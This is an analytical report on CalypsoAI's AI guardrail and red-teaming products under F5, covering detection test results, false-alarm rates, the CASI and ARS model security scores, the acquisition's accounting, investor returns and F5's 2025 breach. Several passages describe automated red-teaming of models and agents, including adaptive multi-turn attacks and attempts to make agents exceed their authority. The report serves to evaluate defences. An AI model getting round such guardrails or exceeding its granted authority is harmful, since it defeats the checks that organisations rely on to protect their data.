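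False alarms are worse for agents because they add up over a task. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls and its errors are independent, an agent that makes 50 harmless calls has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of hitting at least one false alarm. The errors probably aren't independent, since an agent that repeats the same kind of call may trip a scanner every time or never. A false alarm may also stop an agent partway through its task, with a record changed but the letter not sent, whereas a person can reword a blocked prompt.

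Customers can reduce false alarms by avoiding vague wording in custom rules. F5's *Smarter Guardrails, Stronger Security with the New AI Assistant* describes a tool that rewrites vague rules as short lists of what to look for. A company can also run a new guardrail in the flag-only mode for a few weeks and count its mistakes before letting it block anything.

### What independent tests have measured

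SecureIQLab, a security testing laboratory hired by F5, ran the one substantial outside test of detection. It tried AI Guardrails against 19,679 attack prompts in ten categories, and F5 said it had no part in designing or running the test. The product blocked 19,356 prompts, or 98.36%, according to F5 (2026). It stopped 99.33% of prompt injections and 98.68% of attempts to make agents exceed their authority. The lowest category result F5 published was 95.7%, for unsafe outputs.

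This is good evidence that the product recognizes many known attacks. But the score counts only attacks, so a filter that blocked every prompt would have scored 100%. Attackers who can keep trying also tend to find ways past such filters.

SecureIQLab ran a second test on F5's web application firewall and AI Guardrails together, using about 2,000 attacks and harmless requests. Adding AI Guardrails raised protection against attacks on language models from 19% to 97%. The combination stopped 95% of prompt injections, slightly less than in the first test. The overall score of 97.09% also covers ordinary web attacks and bots, so it doesn't show how often AI Guardrails blocked harmless prompts.

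There appears to be no public, independent figure for AI Guardrails' false-alarm rate or for the delay it adds to each request. KuppingerCole, an analyst firm that used the F5 test as an example in a 2026 paper, listed false-positive rates and performance impact among the things buyers should require, and wrote that vendors' claims in this market "are rarely backed by reproducible testing". *Evaluating enterprise AI security*, F5's guide for buyers, recommends that vendors disclose their "false-positive tradeoffs" and that buyers set limits on delay, but F5's public summary of its own result doesn't meet that standard.

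SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* may offer a better comparison. It sets out 32 test scenarios for AI security products, and no vendor has commissioned the tests.

### Red teaming and the security scores

AI Red Team starts with a model or application and a goal, such as getting it to reveal restricted information. It then tries prepared attack prompts, holds longer conversations that adapt to the answers, and checks whether the system around the model can be overloaded or crashed. The customer gets a log of the prompts, showing which attacks worked, and a trace of the attacking agent's decisions. Tests can run on a schedule, since a model that passed earlier may behave differently after an update.

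CalypsoAI said in *Inference Red-Team* that its agents generated more than 10,000 new attack prompts a month. F5 has since described these as "attack techniques". The older wording is more believable, because one technique can produce thousands of slightly different prompts.

F5 encourages customers to turn the findings into guardrails, and AI Remediate automates part of this. This is useful, but it makes a clean second report weaker evidence of security, because the customer has tuned F5's filter against F5's attacks and then tested it with more attacks from F5. A different team might find weaknesses that both products miss.

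F5 also uses its red-teaming tools to score well-known models on the Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI), originally the CalypsoAI Security Index. Scores run from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more secure models. CASI accounts for how often attacks succeed, how much harm a successful attack would do, how difficult the attack is, and the least effort and computing power needed to break the model's defenses, whereas a plain success rate treats all attacks alike.

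The Agentic Resistance Score (ARS), also out of 100, covers a whole AI system, including its tools and document stores. Autonomous attackers target the system over many turns. F5 bases the score on how sophisticated an attacker must be to succeed, how long the system resists, and whether its refusals reveal information that would help the next attempt.

CASI leaves out everything around the model. CalypsoAI's *LLM Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of Alibaba's Qwen3, which had a competitive CASI score but failed against more persistent agent attacks. An ARS result applies only to the system F5 tested, so a customer who connects the same model to different tools would need a new test. Neither score measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, and F5's introduction to the scores doesn't give the weights used to calculate them.

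F5's research arm, F5 Labs, computes and publishes both scores, which is a conflict of interest because F5 sells protection for the models it grades. In November 2026, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* listed Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 first with a CASI score of 98.00, and the tenth-placed model scored 89.15. On the first leaderboard, in February 2025, the fourth-placed model scored 75.06, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Leading models have probably become harder to attack, but the test prompts change every month, so the two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable.

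F5's product page cites a SecureIQLab test in which models' built-in protections blocked only about 13% of sophisticated attacks, which makes those protections look much weaker than the leaderboard does. The two results are compatible because CASI covers common attacks and weighs them by severity and difficulty. But a buyer would think models were nearly defenseless if they saw only the 13% figure, and might wonder why they needed a filter if they saw only the leaderboard.

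### The 2026 additions

F5 launched its AI Security Platform on June 22 and announced the same day that it had bought SurePath AI (F5, 2026). The platform combines AI Guardrails and AI Red Team with tools for setting policy, finding AI use within a company and keeping an audit trail.

SurePath AI addresses a gap that Moderator had from the start, which was that employees could bypass the gateway. Its software analyzes a company's network traffic to find the AI services in use, including unapproved ones, and classifies what people use them for. It also traces agents' tool calls and their connections to MCP servers. F5 can then test or protect the systems SurePath finds. The software works without changes to each application, but it would not detect AI use on a personal phone with a mobile connection.

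In July, F5 linked its software with NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open framework for building safety rules into AI applications. *F5 & NVIDIA tie up on AI guardrails for production* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that F5's software now inspects prompts and responses while NeMo applies the rules inside the application. A security team can change its policy in one place without asking developers to rewrite their code, and developers can switch models without rebuilding the checks.

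In 2023, customers had to send their traffic through CalypsoAI's own gateway. Now NVIDIA's framework or MuleSoft's gateway can carry the traffic while F5 supplies the scanning. This makes AI Guardrails easier to add to an existing system, but also easier to replace, because MuleSoft's customers can choose Amazon's or Microsoft's checks in the same gateway.

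## The sale to F5 and CalypsoAI's place in the market

F5 announced on September 11, 2025, that it would buy CalypsoAI for $180 million. When it completed the purchase on September 26, it recorded a price of $145.2 million. The difference of almost $35 million affects any estimate of what Paladin earned.

The purchase was small for F5, which sells equipment and software that direct and protect traffic to applications. F5 had revenue of $3.09 billion in the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2025), and spent about $500 million that year buying back its own shares.

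### The two prices

In its announcement, F5 described the $180 million as "purchase consideration financed primarily with cash", which allowed for part of the price to be paid in another form. But the $145.2 million in the annual report is all cash and equals the total value F5 assigned to what it bought, so F5 counted only cash as part of the price.

F5's accounts narrow down where the other $34.8 million could have gone. A buyer sometimes takes over the stock options of the acquired company's employees and counts them toward the price. F5 listed the options and stock units still outstanding from its earlier purchases, and none came from CalypsoAI. F5's *Form 10-Q* for the last three months of 2025 shows no further spending on acquisitions either. Neither filing explains the gap, so it remains unclear whether anyone received the money.

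Paladin used the $180 million figure in its announcement. The $145.2 million figure is better documented because it comes from audited accounts and refers to a completed payment.

### What F5 got for the money

| What F5 recorded | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Net tangible assets | $14.2 million | 9.7% |
| Developed technology | $16.9 million | 11.6% |
| Goodwill | $114.2 million | 78.6% |
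| Total | $145.2 million | 100% |

Goodwill is the part of a purchase price that the buyer can't assign to identifiable assets. F5 attributed it mainly to the benefits it expected from combining the two businesses and to intangible assets that accounting rules don't let it list separately. A skilled workforce is the usual example. High goodwill is common when a large company buys a young software company, so the 79% doesn't by itself suggest that F5 overpaid.

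F5 expects the technology to stay useful for an average of 4.21 years, near the bottom of the four-to-fifteen-year range it uses for purchased intangible assets. The estimate seems sensible for software that has to keep up with new attacks every month.

F5 gave a separate value only to CalypsoAI's technology and recorded no asset for customer relationships. It records one for some purchases, when it thinks a company's existing customers are worth something separately from its products.

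These figures are provisional. F5 repeated them unchanged in its filing for the quarter to December 31, 2025, and had until September 26, 2026, to finalize them. Any revision would appear in its next annual report, which it filed on November 17, 2026, according to Earnings Feed's *FFIV*.

### How much business CalypsoAI had

F5 wrote that CalypsoAI's revenue and earnings were "not material" to its own operations. F5 owned CalypsoAI for only four days of that fiscal year, but it applied the same description to its pro forma results, which show the two companies as if they had combined earlier.

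The statement alone puts only a loose limit on CalypsoAI's sales, because many successful startups would be immaterial to a company of F5's size. Revenue of $15 million, for example, would have been about half a percent of F5's, and F5 could reasonably have called that immaterial.

According to the same report, F5 took on a combined $789,000 in deferred revenue from the four companies it bought in fiscal 2025, so CalypsoAI brought at most that much. Deferred revenue is money that customers have paid for services they haven't yet received. If CalypsoAI's customers paid a year in advance and their renewal dates were spread evenly, about half of its annual subscription revenue would have been deferred at any time, so its annual subscriptions would have come to no more than about $1.6 million.

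That estimate depends on billing terms that CalypsoAI never published. Customers who paid monthly, or after the work was done, would not show up in deferred revenue. But together with the missing asset for customer relationships, the estimate suggests that F5 was paying mainly for technology and people, and only slightly for CalypsoAI's existing sales. By contrast, Corellium, which Paladin had agreed to sell to Cellebrite three months earlier for up to $200 million, had about $16 million in revenue.

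### What Paladin may have earned

Neither Paladin's stake in CalypsoAI nor the terms of its shares are public. Paladin's investment of just over $27 million still allows simple arithmetic, assuming that every shareholder was paid in proportion to its stake.

| | At $180 million | At $145.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Stake Paladin needed to break even | 15.0% | 18.6% |
| Proceeds from a **hypothetical** 35% stake | $63.0 million | $50.8 million |
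| Those proceeds as a multiple of $27 million | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Stake Paladin needed to triple its money | 45.0% | 55.8% |

The 35% is only an illustration. Paladin supplied well over half of the money CalypsoAI raised from outside investors, but founders and employees also own part of a startup, and shares sell at a different price in each round.

Paladin probably didn't lose money. Venture investors usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to get their investment back before founders and employees receive anything. If CalypsoAI's investors had the usual right to one times their investment, their claims would have totaled about $43 million. Either sale price would have covered that easily, and Paladin would have recovered its $27 million even if its stake was below the break-even level.

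Paladin Capital Group quoted its founder, Michael Steed, as saying on the day of the announcement that the firm was excited to deliver "excellent returns on capital" to its investors. With the hypothetical 35% stake, Paladin would have roughly doubled its money. That is a good result, especially as at least half of the money seems to have gone in only in 2023, but many venture investors would want to triple their money before calling a return excellent. To do that, Paladin would have needed to own around half of the company. It may have had such a stake, or share terms that entitled it to more than a proportional share of the proceeds, but Steed gave no figure.

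The sale alone can't have made Cyber Fund II a success. Even if Paladin had owned all of CalypsoAI, $180 million would have been less than half of the fund's $372 million. Paladin called the sale the fund's fifth successful exit, so the fund also had proceeds from other exits.

### Other buyers and other startups

Larger security and network companies bought at least five comparable startups between August 2024 and September 2025. The prices below, except CalypsoAI's, are rough figures from press reports at the time.

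| Announced | Startup | Buyer | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Robust Intelligence | Cisco | About $400 million |
| April 2025 | Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | $650 million to $700 million |
| August 2025 | Prompt Security | SentinelOne | About $250 million |
| September 2025 | CalypsoAI | F5 | $180 million announced, $145.2 million recorded |
| September 2025 | Lakera | Check Point | About $300 million |
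| September 2025 | Pangea | CrowdStrike | About $260 million |

If these reports are even roughly right, CalypsoAI sold for less than the other five. It had been in the field as long as any of them, so Paladin's early start didn't lead to a higher price for CalypsoAI than for its rivals.

Paladin's Mourad Yesayan said the F5 deal "demonstrates the immense value" in generative AI security. Purchases by six large companies partly support this, because each company decided that it needed such a product and that buying one was better than building it. But four of the six deals came within about six weeks, and a company that sees its rivals buying may pay partly to avoid being left without a product. The prices are therefore better evidence of what security companies expected than of what their customers were spending.

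The purchases are less encouraging for anyone who hoped to build a lasting, independent AI security company. Security startups of all kinds usually end up as part of larger companies, so the purchases may have little to do with AI. One likely reason is the cost of selling to big organizations. F5 had 2,186 sales and marketing employees at the end of fiscal 2025 and spent $860.5 million on sales and marketing that year, about twenty times what CalypsoAI raised in total. A startup with a good filter still has to reach the same customers, many of whom already have a contract with F5 or Cisco.

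F5 justified the purchase partly by quoting the research firm Gartner's view that companies "must retain independence from any single AI model or hosting provider", a condition all six buyers meet.

Competition has grown accordingly. Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA also offer guardrails, which brings the number of large companies with products in this field to at least nine. Investors still fund startups, as Paladin's $4 million seed round for Dam Secure in January 2026 shows. But a new company selling a general-purpose prompt filter would face much bigger rivals than CalypsoAI did in 2023.

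### Customers and sales since the purchase

F5 named two CalypsoAI customers when it announced the deal: Palantir and SGK, which produces packaging and brand designs. Paladin added "multiple Fortune 500 enterprises" without naming them. Neither F5 nor Paladin disclosed how many customers CalypsoAI had or how much they paid.

Palantir is an impressive customer because it handles sensitive data for armed forces and intelligence agencies. But it also had other ties to CalypsoAI, through the FedStart program and their shared investor 8VC. A large bank with no such ties would have been better evidence of demand in the wider market.

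F5's chief executive, François Locoh-Donou, wrote in his letter to shareholders that more than 30 customers were "already deploying AI use cases powered by F5". That figure covers F5's whole AI business, including moving data to models and managing traffic in AI data centers, not just AI security.

F5's accounts don't show how well CalypsoAI's products sell, because F5 reports its business as a single segment and doesn't list AI security revenue separately. It divides product revenue into systems, which are mostly hardware, and several kinds of software. In the first full quarter after the purchase, systems revenue rose 37% while total product revenue rose 11%, according to Quartr's *F5 (FFIV) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026). Software revenue, which would include CalypsoAI's products, therefore grew by less than 11% or shrank.

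F5's total revenue was $917.4 million in the quarter that ended in September 2026, up 13.3% from a year earlier, according to StockStory's *F5 (NASDAQ:FFIV) beats Q3 CY2026 sales expectations but stock drops* (2026). One percent of that is about $9 million, so AI security sales could have grown to several times what CalypsoAI sold as an independent company and still barely affected the total.

The clearest recent sign of F5's intentions is its plan to double the number of salespeople who specialize in AI security and more than double its marketing for those products, according to Bishop (2026), in *F5 stock suffers worst day in more than a decade*. A company wouldn't normally do this for a product it thought had no future. But F5 could have decided to spend more either because customers were asking for more than the current team could handle or because the product wasn't selling without more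 promotion.

Along with these plans, F5 forecast slower revenue growth and lower profit margins for fiscal 2027. Shareholders disliked the forecast, and F5's shares fell about 20% on October 28, 2026. Bishop linked the fall to spending on AI. F5 can afford to invest in AI security for years before it pays off, which CalypsoAI could not have done alone, but it has to defend that spending to investors who can't yet see the resulting sales.

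### F5's own security breach

On October 15, 2025, nineteen days after it completed the purchase, F5 disclosed that hackers working for a foreign government had broken into its systems. They had kept their access for a long time and stolen files. F5 released fixes for serious, previously undisclosed vulnerabilities in BIG-IP, its main product line.

F5 was already responding to the breach before it told the public, since it assigned $3 million of the costs to the fiscal year that ended on September 30. F5 said it spent another $17.5 million in the following three months. In December a shareholder filed a proposed class action accusing the company and some of its executives of misleading investors about its cybersecurity. F5 said it would fight the case.

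F5 has not connected the breach with CalypsoAI's software, but the breach is still relevant to anyone considering that software. A system that scans every prompt has access to whatever employees and agents send to a model, including customer records and source code, and a hacker inside the system could read all of it. Customers can reduce this risk by running AI Guardrails on their own machines, although they would still depend on F5 for safe updates.

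The breach seems to have done little damage to F5's sales. The company had warned that it might lose some revenue in the short term, but Quartr reported minimal disruption to demand in the next quarter, when revenue rose 7.3%. Most large customers would find it slow and expensive to replace F5's equipment, so they had reason to install the fixes and stay. A company choosing its first AI guardrail has no such equipment to replace, and F5's overall revenue doesn't show whether any of those buyers chose a competitor because of the breach.
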